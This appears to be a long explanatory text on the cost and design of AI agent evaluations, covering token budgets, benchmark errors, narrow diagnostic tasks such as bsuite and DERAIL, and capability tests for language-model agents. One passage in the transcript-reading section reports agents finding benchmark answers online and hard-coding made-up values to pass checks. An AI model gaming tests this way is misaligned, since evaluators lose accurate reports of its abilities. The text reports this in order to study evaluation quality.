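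A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all the unsuccessful attempts ran out of budget. At $300 per attempt, running the four models that resolved none would have cost about $82,000.

Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the test, puts the cost of Astra's run at roughly $20,000. The real cost was probably higher, because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices and the testers' software counted its spending at an older model's rates, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in a footnote that the attempts that hit the $300 limit had actually spent $545 to $572 each. At those rates, all 68 attempts come to about $36,000 to $38,000, while $20,000 is about what they would have cost if each had stopped at $300.

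One attempt disproved a conjecture at a true cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because it was over the limit. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. The benchmark run and these further attempts cost over $220,000 in total. Astra resolved its original two conjectures every time it tried them, six out of six times for one and four out of four for the other, so those successes weren't luck. It resolved the other three less reliably, succeeding in two of four attempts at one and one of three at each of the others.

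### A score depends on the budget

If the limit had been $500, Astra would have scored 3 out of 68 instead of 2 in the same run. In general, let $t_i$ be the number of tokens an agent needs to solve task $i$, with $t_i$ infinite if it would never succeed. Its score with a budget of $b$ tokens per task is then

$$S(b) = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } t_i \le b}{n}$$

for $n$ tasks. This can only rise or stay level as $b$ grows. A tester who stops every run at $b$ learns $t_i$ for the solved tasks, but can't tell whether an unsolved task needed slightly more or was beyond the agent altogether. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do.

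In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) traced such curves by letting agents run much longer than usual on benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. The study calls the computation an agent uses while working on a task "test-time compute". About 8% of AISI's own narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only when agents could use 10 million tokens or more, and some of those took up to 50 million. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code, and helps little where feedback is weak.

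This is compatible with HAL's finding that more reasoning often didn't help, because the two experiments changed different things. HAL raised the reasoning setting, which changes how the agent behaves from the first step and can make it worse. AISI counted successes as the tokens accumulated, so its curves couldn't fall.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because agents use more tokens on tasks that take people longer. AISI found this pattern by comparing the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the time a skilled person would need. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and models completed it only when allowed at least 30 million tokens.

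The token budget affects both how capable models appear and how fast they appear to improve. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on its cybersecurity tasks, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper on a logarithmic scale with the larger budget. This means the horizon's doubling time was about three eighths shorter.

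At Opus 4.1's price for input tokens, 2.5 million tokens cost $37.50 and 50 million cost $750. If 100 tasks all used their full budget, they would cost $3,750 at the smaller budget and $75,000 at the larger one. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which extra tokens don't help a model complete harder tasks. It is also trying to forecast results at large budgets from cheaper runs, which it lists as an open question.

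Shi and colleagues save money in the opposite way, by stopping runs early. They trained a program on old runs to detect when an agent is about to succeed or fail. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs early and correctly predicted the outcome of 95% of those. This saved 26% of the steps and changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. The method works when a new agent behaves like old ones. If newer agents are better at recovering after a long unproductive stretch, as AISI's results suggest they may be, the program might stop some of them just before they recover.

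The formula for $S(b)$ also doesn't account for the possibility that an agent that knows its budget may plan around it. Astra had a tool that reported how much money it had left. Because of the pricing error, the tool showed about $140 remaining when the agent had already spent its $300. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a model with the right figure might have worked differently. So cutting off a longer run at $300 doesn't always show what an agent would have scored with a $300 budget.

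### Falling prices and rising bills

If computation gets cheaper every year, a tester might expect these costs to solve themselves. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the trend on three benchmarks (science questions, competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified) from April 2024 to November 2025. For each model they multiplied the tokens it used by the lowest price on offer at the time, and then fitted

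$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2 t$$

Here $t$ is time in years and $s$ is the score. The logit, $\ln(s/(1-s))$, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further gains are harder. The coefficient $\beta_2$ shows how fast the price of a given score changes. Among the models that gave the best value, that price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models became larger and reasoned for longer. Suppose it costs $1,000 to test the leading model today. In a year, it would cost $100 to $200 to get the same score with a newer model, but testing the new leading model would cost $3,000 to $18,000 if the trend continued.

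The rise may not hold for every benchmark. On HAL, Opus 4.1 cost $1,351 for 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in 2025, or $27 a task. The three frontier models that Shi and colleagues list for June 2026 cost less than $2 a task on the full set. The real drop is smaller than these figures suggest, because the scaffolds differ and HAL's figure ignores discounts for repeated text. Gundlach and colleagues also had only 19 models for SWE-bench Verified, and their other two benchmarks are question sets. Their range is a fair guide to what happened with question sets up to late 2025, but a weak one for predicting the cost of agent tests.

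In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) concluded from the two trends that evaluation is most expensive when its results are most useful for preparing. When a capability first appears, an agent needs a lot of expensive computation to show it, so a thorough evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year. Soon afterwards, the capability becomes cheap enough for many people to use. A tester who waits for the price to fall will therefore learn about it at about the same time as everyone else.

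Cottier estimated that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, a much wider and mostly higher range than Gundlach and colleagues found. They attribute part of the difference to his use of prices per token, which misses the growing number of tokens that newer models use. His argument still holds with their lower figures. If a $20,000 evaluation costs $2,000 to $4,000 a year later, a year's warning costs an extra $16,000 to $18,000. That could be a bargain for a government worried about cyberattacks, while the shop can reasonably wait.

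An agent's cost can be compared with what a person would charge by dividing it by the number of hours the person would take. The 30 million tokens for AISI's 20-hour attack would cost $450 at Opus 4.1's price for input tokens, or $22.50 an hour. If the agent succeeds only half the time, each success costs twice that. For forecasts, it matters whether this hourly rate rises as tasks get longer. AISI found that the tokens needed grow in proportion to human time or somewhat more slowly, which suggests a steady or falling rate if the price per token stays the same. But it also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, which imply much faster growth. It hadn't yet published the analysis behind either claim. If the hourly rate does rise, agents will be able to do some long jobs well before anyone would want to pay for them.

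### Making the tasks

Realistic tasks are slow to write. The most time-consuming part of PaperBench was writing the checklists. Starace and colleagues wrote each one with an author of the original paper, which took several weeks from first reading to final approval. They divided the requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. They also found it hard to train other people to write checklists of the same quality, so hiring more people would not have sped up the work much.

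The best score in the main experiment, 21%, also means little without a human score to compare it with. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. After a week they let only the best attempt at each paper continue. On three of the papers, the best attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 reached 26.6%. The agent was ahead at first, so a test limited to a few hours would have favoured it, but its score hardly rose after the first hour and people overtook it after about a day.

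This human baseline is useful but rough. It uses the best result from three people, while the agent's figure is an average over its runs. The participants also chose the papers they felt most confident about, and they could use AI assistants. With only four papers and a few people on each, a different group might have produced quite a different figure.

Larger human baselines take a lot of expert time. RE-Bench, from the research organisation METR, has seven machine-learning research tasks, each with an eight-hour limit. Hugging Face reports that RE-Bench's human baseline includes 71 expert attempts, which could total up to 568 hours of work.

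Baselines cost more for longer tasks, which helps explain why sets of long tasks are small. RE-Bench has seven tasks and PaperBench has 20. Timing five experts on one 20-hour task would cost $10,000 at $100 an hour, and the task might turn out to be faulty. With 20 pass-or-fail tasks and a 50% success rate, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. Estimating a time horizon of 14 hours requires tasks both shorter and longer than that, and if few of them are long, one or two can change the estimate substantially. AISI's 20-hour figure for its simulated attack is an estimate of how long an expert would take.

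Checking proofs automatically in Lean costs almost nothing, but it can make the task harder in ways the tester didn't intend. An AI system's 18-page proof of another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. An agent could have the right idea and still run out of money while writing the proof in Lean, so Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

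### Tasks that break or wear out

Testers keep finding errors in benchmarks that people already rely on. Epoch AI's older FrontierMath collection consists of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. According to systems-analysis.ru, a reference site, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12 in June 2026, which together make up 42% of the collection. Scores from before and after the revision aren't directly comparable, so someone has to pay to run the old models again.

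Errors in tasks can raise or lower scores. Hugging Face cites the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, where an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks. A task that nobody can solve lowers scores and costs more to run, because agents will spend their whole budget on it. Adamczewski and Bloom mention another set of open mathematical problems whose makers estimate that 10% to 40% have no solution of the kind the test requires.

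Sometimes grading errors become visible only when agents get good. CORE-Bench Hard asks agents to reproduce the results of 45 research papers using the original code. Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for the benchmark, and Opus 4.5 later scored 78% with Claude Code. When the team checked the grading by hand, Opus 4.5's score rose to 95.5%. The automatic grader had apparently rejected eight correct answers, an number of errors that could have looked like ordinary failures when agents were failing half the tasks.

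The HAL team then declared the benchmark solved. It had become saturated, meaning that the best agents scored too high for it to separate them. The work that went into building the tasks is then of little further use for comparing the best agents, but the tasks can still be used to check whether a cheaper agent has caught up. The later run cost $87, while the earlier one with Opus 4.1 cost $412.

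Open problems also become less useful for testing once their solutions are published, because solving them doesn't show much about a model that has trained on those solutions. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), shows that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, about two months after the test began. OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month accounted for many of them. Epoch plans to monitor how far training on published solutions becomes a problem. Testers can leave out the solved conjectures when they compare models trained on the solutions, which would reduce the set to 51 if no one solves any more.

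### Reading what the agents did

A tester can find many of these faults by reading transcripts, but HAL's total 2.5 billion tokens, far too many for people to read. Kapoor and colleagues had GPT-5 search a sample of 2,184 transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour. Some agents had found the benchmark's answers online, and others had written made-up values into their code to pass the checks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Even without the obstacle, the agent might have failed later for another reason.

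The search also exposed a serious mistake in an official scaffold for τ-bench. The scaffold showed agents worked examples taken from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with it and had to discard them all. The final scores alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

At $1.25 per million tokens, having GPT-5 read all 2.5 billion tokens once would cost about $3,100, or 8% of what the runs cost. Several searches for different problems would cost several times as much. People who checked samples of the flagged transcripts agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the benchmark, but they didn't measure how many problems the search had missed.

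A tester who finds that an agent cheated must still decide how to score the run. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, ten of them by looking up the answer. Its score is 60% if those ten count as passes, 50% if they count as failures, and 56% if they are removed, leaving 50 passes out of 90. Removing them assumes that, without cheating, the agent would have done about as well on those ten tasks as on the other 90. That may be generous, since agents may be more likely to cheat on tasks they can't solve. Starace and colleagues gave a score of zero to runs that used forbidden websites, but this affected only 10 of 646 runs, so the choice made little difference. If an agent cheats often, the scoring rule could affect the result more than the choice between two models.

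### Who can pay

Most university groups can afford one pass over a coding benchmark for $760, but not repeated passes over the long benchmarks. Comparing six models on PaperBench with three attempts each would cost about $170,000 at Hugging Face's figure of $9,500. Hugging Face argues that money now limits academics, journalists and even government safety institutes before technical skill does, which leaves the companies that build the models as the main source of reliable results about them. PaperBench comes from one of those companies, OpenAI. AISI's experiments suggest that at least one government institute can still afford large budgets. Even groups with enough money may need permission to spend it, because Kapoor and colleagues found that Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month and that larger evaluations needed special approval.

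Testers could cut costs by sharing their runs. Companies, universities and auditors often test the same models on the same benchmarks and publish only a final score, so nobody else can reuse the runs. Hugging Face's article promotes a shared format for complete results and claims that using each expensive run twice would save more than all methods of shortening benchmarks combined. This is doubtful for agents, because using every run twice would halve the cost, while the article reports that choosing tasks carefully already cuts it by a factor of 2 to 3.5. But the two savings can be combined, and shared logs also help researchers answer new questions. Hardy and colleagues could study the effect of scaffolds because HAL's results were available, and Shi and colleagues trained their early-stopping program on more than 21,000 old runs.

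Published transcripts can also leak a benchmark's answers into the training data of later models, so HAL encrypts its files to keep automated scrapers from reading them. Old logs can go out of date without warning. One provider replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that results from before and after the change can't be compared. New agents, which testers most want to know about, have no earlier runs to share, so someone still has to pay full price to test each one at least once.

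## How a narrow task isolates one capability

The cost of that first test depends on the task. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) describes a suite of narrow tasks, bsuite, on which a full evaluation of one agent cost less than $6 at August 2019 prices. The agent, DQN, is a small neural network that starts untrained and learns each task by trial and error, which takes only ordinary processor time. A language-model agent is already trained and uses paid tokens at every step, so the cost of evaluating it can't be compared with the $6. The paper's method of designing tasks applies to language-model agents better than its cost figure does.

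An agent plays each bsuite task up to 10,000 times. Each play is an episode, and a run here means all the episodes together. The score depends on both how quickly the agent learns and how well it plays by the end.

### Rules for writing the tasks

Osband and colleagues want every task to have five qualities. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) gives three rules for a similar suite, which tests methods for learning from human demonstrations and preferences.

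| Rule | Suite | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | bsuite | Performance corresponds to one key issue, such as memory | A score that nobody can interpret |
| Simple | bsuite | The task has no confusing extras | Failure for an unrelated reason |
| Challenging | bsuite | The task pushes agents beyond their normal range | Scores that bunch together at the top |
| Scalable | bsuite | The tester can raise the difficulty smoothly | A conclusion that holds at only one setting |
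| Fast | bsuite | Results arrive within 30 minutes on a standard processor | Long waits and too few repeats |
| Isolation | DERAIL | Each task tests one capability, or the absence of one known flaw | Several possible explanations for one failure |
| Parsimony | DERAIL | Each task is as simple as possible | Noisy results, and tasks that some agents can't run |
| Coverage | DERAIL | The suite as a whole tests a broad range | An agent that passes everything but lacks something untested |

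A task can be both simple and challenging if only the target capability gets harder to exercise. In the shop's price-conversion test, extending the routine edits from two hours to four makes the task a harder test of memory. Vaguer instructions also make the task harder, but the extra failures give no information about memory. Coverage, however, conflicts with the other rules, because a suite needs more tasks when each one is narrower.

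### Remembering one bit

In bsuite's memory-length task, the agent walks down a corridor of $N$ steps. A cue at the start shows which way to turn at the far end. At step $t$ the agent observes

$$o_t = (c_t,\ t/N)$$

where $c_1$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability and $c_t = 0$ at every later step. Only the last action counts, and it earns the reward if it equals $c_1$. The agent has nothing to explore on the way, and since $t/N$ works as a clock, it doesn't need to count steps either.

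Osband and colleagues tested three agents at lengths from 1 to 100. DQN and a variant called Bootstrapped DQN learned nothing at any length above 1, because their networks receive only the current observation and can't store the cue. The other agent, A2C, has a recurrent network, which passes information from each step to the next. It did well at every length up to 30 and performed no better than chance beyond that.

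This cutoff matches how A2C was trained. A recurrent network learns by tracing its errors back through earlier steps, and A2C's training went back only 30. In a longer corridor the cue lay outside that window, so training couldn't connect it to the reward. A tester could check this explanation by doubling the window and seeing whether the cutoff moves to 60.

A test at a single length would have missed the cause, because A2C passes at $N = 20$ and fails at $N = 50$, and neither result alone shows a cutoff at 30. The summary score also hides the cause. It is the share of runs in which the agent loses less than 75% as much reward as a random agent would, which here means turning the wrong way in fewer than 37.5% of episodes. The test uses more short lengths than long ones, so an agent with a sharp cutoff at 30 passes at about three quarters of the lengths. An agent that failed at a quarter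 of the lengths for unrelated reasons would get the same score, and only the curve of results against $N$ would distinguish the two.

A companion task fixes the length at 2 and raises the number of bits from 1 to 100. It tests how much an agent can remember rather than how long it can remember it.

### Finding a reward that luck won't find

bsuite's deep-sea task tests exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of an $N \times N$ grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right each time. Moving left is free and moving right costs $0.01/N$, but an agent that moves right at every step earns a reward of 1. An agent that follows the small immediate rewards therefore learns to go left, away from the prize. Which of the two actions means "right" varies from square to square, so repeating one action doesn't work.

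An agent that acts at random finds the prize with probability $2^{-N}$ in each episode. That is 1 in 1,024 at $N = 10$, about one in a million at $N = 20$, and about one in a quadrillion at $N = 50$. To solve a large grid, an agent has to direct its exploration towards what it hasn't tried.

DQN, which explores by taking a random action 5% of the time, failed on large grids, and so did A2C. Bootstrapped DQN trains an ensemble of networks to estimate where it is uncertain, and uses those estimates to guide exploration. Its learning time grew gradually up to $N = 50$, the largest grid in the test. An agent could have solved a small fixed grid by luck, but how its learning time grows with $N$ shows whether it explores efficiently.

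Osband and colleagues also varied the ensemble's size from 1 to 30 networks. Ensembles of fewer than ten couldn't solve large grids, but those with ten or more solved them reliably. This supports the claim that deep sea measures exploration, because the score rose when they strengthened the part of the agent that guides exploration. Larger ensembles also improved scores on other tasks in the suite, but exploration scores improved the most.

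### Seven scores for each agent

bsuite combines its task scores into a profile with seven parts: basic learning, memory, exploration, credit assignment, generalisation, robustness to noise and robustness to the scale of rewards. Credit assignment means working out which earlier action led to a later reward. To measure robustness to noise, the suite repeats its basic tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with five levels of random noise in the rewards. Everything else stays the same, so if scores fall steadily as the noise rises, the noise is the likely cause.

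| Agent | Memory | Exploration | The other five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Very poor | Very poor | Good |
| Bootstrapped DQN | Very poor | Much better than DQN | About the same as DQN |
| A2C | Best of the three | Poor | Usually worse than the other two |

An overall average would probably put Bootstrapped DQN first and hide its lack of working memory. But the seven scores aren't fully separate. Pole balancing counts towards basic learning, credit assignment and generalisation, so doing badly at it can lower all three scores.

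Osband and colleagues compare the suite to unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on single parts of a program. Suppose a team changes an agent to explore better, but its results on a large game don't improve. The change may not work, or exploration may not have been the problem. Another run of the game might take days and cost thousands of dollars. With the narrow tasks, the team could find out much sooner that the agent can't assign credit over more than 20 steps, and would have a better idea of what to fix.

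### What DERAIL's tasks exposed

DERAIL's clearest finding comes from two tasks that differ only in the sign of the reward. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or end the episode early. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should stop. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL, a method for imitating an expert. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third had the opposite results.

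The implementations therefore had a built-in bias towards long or short episodes, regardless of what the expert did. If only one of the two tasks had been used, a faulty implementation could have looked like an expert. A benchmark that rewards agents for surviving longer would have the same problem.

Other tasks showed differences between ways of learning. In Branching, an agent must make ten correct choices in a row before it gets any reward. Methods that imitate demonstrations tended to do well because the demonstrations contain the whole path. DRLHP, which learns from preferences between pairs of its own attempts, often struggled because it had to find the path itself. In InitShift, the expert and the learner start from different places, so the demonstrations were no help, and only DRLHP succeeded.

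NoisyObs shows that a narrow task can measure a capability its designers didn't intend. It gives an agent its position in a grid and a list of irrelevant random numbers, and a longer list should make the task harder. Yet DRLHP's average result was better with 50 random numbers than with 5. Freire and colleagues suspect that the noise helped the agent explore by keeping its behaviour varied. If so, DRLHP's low score with 5 numbers partly reflected poor exploration.

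Freire and colleagues then tried three ways to make DRLHP explore more. When it took random actions 10% of the time while generating attempts for comparison, its results were similar or much better on every task. A bonus for unfamiliar situations improved results on Branching but worsened them when the agent had to walk to a goal in a large grid, apparently because it explored too much. The tasks were small enough that the researchers could repeat each experiment 15 times. They chose the tasks partly from their own experience and from flaws that others had documented, so the suite is likely to be better at catching known kinds of fault than new ones.

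### One rich world with many scores

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) presents Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. The agent has to find food and water, fight monsters and build tools in a world that changes every episode. Crafter records 22 achievements separately, from collecting wood to mining a diamond. Hafner trained each method ten times, and each run took under 24 hours on one GPU. The recommended protocol for Atari takes over 2,000 GPU-days.

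If $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which an agent unlocks achievement $i$, the overall score is

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1$$

This gives extra weight to rare successes. Raising the success rate on diamonds from 0% to 1% adds about 13 times as much to the sum as raising it on wood from 90% to 95%. In 2021, human experts scored 50.5%, the best learning agent (DreamerV2) scored 10.0%, and random actions scored 1.6%.

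Success rates for separate achievements can also show where an agent gets stuck. DreamerV2 placed a table in 85.7% of episodes, made a wood pickaxe in 59.6%, collected stone in 42.7% and made a stone pickaxe in 0.2%. Each achievement requires the one before it. So DreamerV2 made a wood pickaxe in about 70% of the episodes where it placed a table, and collected stone in about 72% of the episodes where it made a wood pickaxe, but made a stone pickaxe in only 0.5% of the episodes where it collected stone.

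To make a stone tool in Crafter, an agent must stand near a table while holding both wood and stone. When DreamerV2 fails, it may have lost track of the table, used up its wood or never tried the combination, and the scores don't show which. An achievement's name can also mislead. Random actions unlocked "wake up" in 93.6% of episodes, while human experts did so in 73%. Hafner did not group the achievements under headings such as memory and exploration because he considered any grouping subjective.

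Crafter gives 22 results from one training run, but the results overlap, and researchers haven't agreed which capabilities they measure. It is useful for quickly finding an agent's weak points, which researchers can then investigate with narrow tasks. *CrafterDojo* (2025) still recommends the game for rapid checks before researchers move to more complex worlds.

### Hidden demands

A task can look narrow and still require something its designer overlooked. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives an example from research on dogs. Experimenters put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and researchers first concluded that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later researchers found that the container distracted the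 dogs, and several other measures now suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

Understanding the instructions is a common hidden demand in tests of language models. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested word prediction both by asking a model which word was likely to come next and by reading off the probability it gave to the right word. Across this and three other abilities, the more demanding format gave lower scores, and the gap was largest for smaller and less trained models. Hidden demands can therefore exaggerate the difference between a weak model and a strong one.

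They can also distort human baselines. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses a grammar comparison in which people received context that the models didn't.

Removing a test's instructions doesn't fully isolate one capability. *CheeseBench* (2026) gives language models versions of experiments designed for rodents, with reward as the only feedback. The models have no task-specific instructions to misread, but they have to work out the goal themselves.

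A tester can instead score a hidden demand separately. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) does this for agents that choose moves under fixed rules:

$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{legal}) \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{legal})$$

Suppose an agent makes legal moves 60% of the time and half of those are correct, for a pass rate of 30%. If an update raises the share of legal moves to 90% and half of those are still correct, the pass rate rises to 45%. The agent has become better at following the rules, but no better at choosing among legal moves.

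The most direct remedy is a control version that removes only one demand. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) uses two versions of the corridor with a cue. In the passive version, the agent sees the cue at its starting point. In the active version, the cue is one step to the left, so the agent must first walk away from the junction, and it is rewarded for doing so only at the end. Both versions require memory over the full length of the task, but only the active one requires credit assignment over that length.

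Agents built on Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, solved the passive version with a cue 1,500 steps in the past but failed the active version at 250 steps. The agents had enough memory and could reach the junction, so Ni and colleagues concluded that credit assignment was holding them back. Researchers using only the active version could have blamed poor memory. Ni and colleagues found five existing tasks that were designed to test memory but also required credit assignment over the whole task. bsuite's memory length task doesn't have this flaw.

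The shop could make a control version by repeating the remark about cents just before the agent converts the price. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time with the reminder and 50% without it, forgetting plausibly explains the gap. If it succeeds only 55% of the time with the reminder, most of its failures have another cause.

### Shortcuts

An agent can also pass a test without using the target capability. Voudouris and colleagues recall Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its owner. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that agents in 3D navigation tests often rely on what they currently see instead of long-term memory.

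The shop agent might guess that a T-shirt priced at 1999 costs 19.99, even if it has forgotten the remark. The tester can check for this by never telling some agents about the cents. Let $s$ be the success rate on the normal test, $f$ the rate when nobody gives the agent the fact, and $r$ the rate with the reminder. The share of the possible benefit from memory that the agent achieves is then

$$m = \frac{s - f}{r - f}$$

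With $s$ at 55%, $f$ at 20% and $r$ at 90%, $m$ is 0.5. If $f$ is close to $r$, the test hardly measures memory, and the tester should choose a fact that the agent can't guess. The memory-length task does this by choosing its cue at random. Testers can also control for other abilities by changing the agent instead of the task. The POBAX benchmark, for example, measures how much adding memory improves an agent's results.

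Testing whether an agent learns from experience requires several control conditions. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) tests Minecraft agents with no earlier experience, with related experience, with unrelated experience, and with shuffled related experience. If unrelated experience helps as much as related experience, the agent probably isn't using what it learned about the task.

### Practice on the format

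A model may do well because its developers trained it on similar tasks, even if it has never seen the test's answers. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating but shows that it distorts comparisons. On the knowledge test MMLU, newer models seemed to score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. To compare them fairly, the researchers gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks before testing it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that old and new models then followed the same trend. This remedy requires training each model further, which outside testers can't always do.

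Separating the training tasks from the test tasks is easier but less effective. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) draws its training tasks from one range of ID numbers and its 256 final test tasks from another. This stops an agent from memorising particular layouts, but the agent can still practise the format. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) goes further by separating the training environments from the test environments.

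A test of learning also needs training tasks that are suitably related to the test tasks. *GDPevo* (2026) warns that if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, an agent may improve by reusing a template. If they are unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement shows nothing about the agent's ability to learn. *GDPevo* therefore spreads individual rules over five training tasks and combines them in new ways in five test tasks.

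### When success doesn't carry over

A task with every distraction removed can be so simple that success on it predicts little about performance on other tasks. Ni and colleagues also tested their agents on an image-based version of the passive task, in which an agent sees a colour, collects apples for a while and then must find the matching colour. At long delays, the Transformer agents chose correctly only about a third of the time, close to the best an agent without memory could do. Longer episodes contained more apples, so the reward for remembering the colour became a smaller part of the total, and the agents had less incentive to learn to remember it.

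*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) compares controlled tests of agents to wind tunnels. Engineers can compare two wings under the same airflow, but the measurements may not predict how either wing will perform in untested conditions.

A narrow task may also cover only part of a capability. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* points out that most memory tests check whether an agent keeps information, and few check whether it replaces outdated information. If a colleague converts the shop's prices from cents to euros halfway through the job, an agent that remembers the prices were in cents but doesn't update that information will misread the new prices.

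Testers can address both problems by using several different tasks for the same capability, including some with more realistic detail. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) recommends converging evidence from independent experiments, after finding that small changes in wording affected language models' results. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) provides 32 robot tasks in 12 categories that depend on memory and are more realistic than a bare corridor but less so than a real job. If an agent passes the corridor task but fails a robot task, the tester can add the robot task's details to the corridor one at a time until the agent starts to fail.

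## Capability tests for language-model agents and what they predict

Testers measure individual capabilities of language-model agents in three main ways. They write separate tasks for each capability, score the steps within a longer task, or test one capability in depth.

### Separate tasks for each capability

*MMAU* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 models on understanding, reasoning, planning, problem-solving and self-correction. Its 20 tasks use 3,220 prompts from areas such as mathematics, programming and tool use. The prompts are fixed texts, so a model never acts in a live environment. In one kind of self-correction item, the model reads a conversation in which a correct tool call has just returned "429: too many requests", and it passes if it repeats the call.

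Yin and colleagues separate planning from problem-solving by splitting the work between two models. A planner writes a strategy without hinting at the answer, and a solver receives the problem and the strategy. Changing only the planner tests planning, and changing only the solver tests problem-solving. On mathematics problems, a high-quality plan raised Command R's score from 8% to 33%. This suggests that poor planning caused many of its failures, although a good plan may also include some of the problem-solving. GPT-4o's score also rose, from 53% to 61%, when it wrote its own plan first, so some of the benefit comes simply from having a planning stage.

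The main result was that models differed more in self-correction than in problem-solving. GPT-4o scored 56% and Mixtral-8x22B 49% on problem-solving without tools, but 44% and 18% on self-correction. These models are now old. The capabilities measured are also less distinct than their labels suggest. For 15 of the 18 models, the reasoning and planning scores are within three points of each other, and the planner test was designed to measure both. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble separating compound capabilities.

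*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark from Meta, uses an environment that changes while the agent works. Its scenarios test whether agents can meet time limits, cope with noisy events, resolve ambiguous requests and work with other agents. A similar test for the shop might require the agent to cancel an order unless the customer replies within three minutes, while unrelated emails keep arriving. A program checks every action that changes something, so a tester can see which action was wrong. The results show trade-offs between reasoning, efficiency and robustness. Every scenario also requires ordinary skill with tools, so a low score on time limits means little unless the agent is also tested on a similar scenario without one.

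### Scoring the steps of a longer job

T-Eval divides tool use into planning, reasoning, retrieving, understanding, instructing and reviewing, and scores each separately. It has 23,305 test cases and averages 5.8 tool calls per query, according to *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025). It compares each step with a reference solution. An item built this way for the shop would give the agent a correct record of the database move so far and require only the next call, such as a search for files that contain prices.

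A single model can score very differently on these steps. *ToLeaP* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 94 on retrieving and 46 on understanding in the plain-text version of the test. In the version that uses JSON, a strict data format, it scored 62 on retrieving and 50 on understanding. The gap between the two skills is 47 points in plain text and 13 in JSON, so the model's profile depends heavily on the test format.

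Starting every item from a correct record prevents an early mistake from affecting later scores. But the test then can't show what an agent does after its own mistake. MMAU's tool-use task has the same limitation, because it replaces all the earlier turns with correct ones.

### Testing planning in depth

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 4,209 planning cases across 22 domains and five settings.

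| Setting | Cases | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 1,109 | Write the complete plan and all tool calls before acting |
| Next steps | 900 | Choose the next one to three actions in a half-finished run |
| Extra tools | 1,500 | Plan with 2 to 10 irrelevant tools added to the list |
| Broken tool | 300 | Recover when a tool returns an error and an alternative exists |
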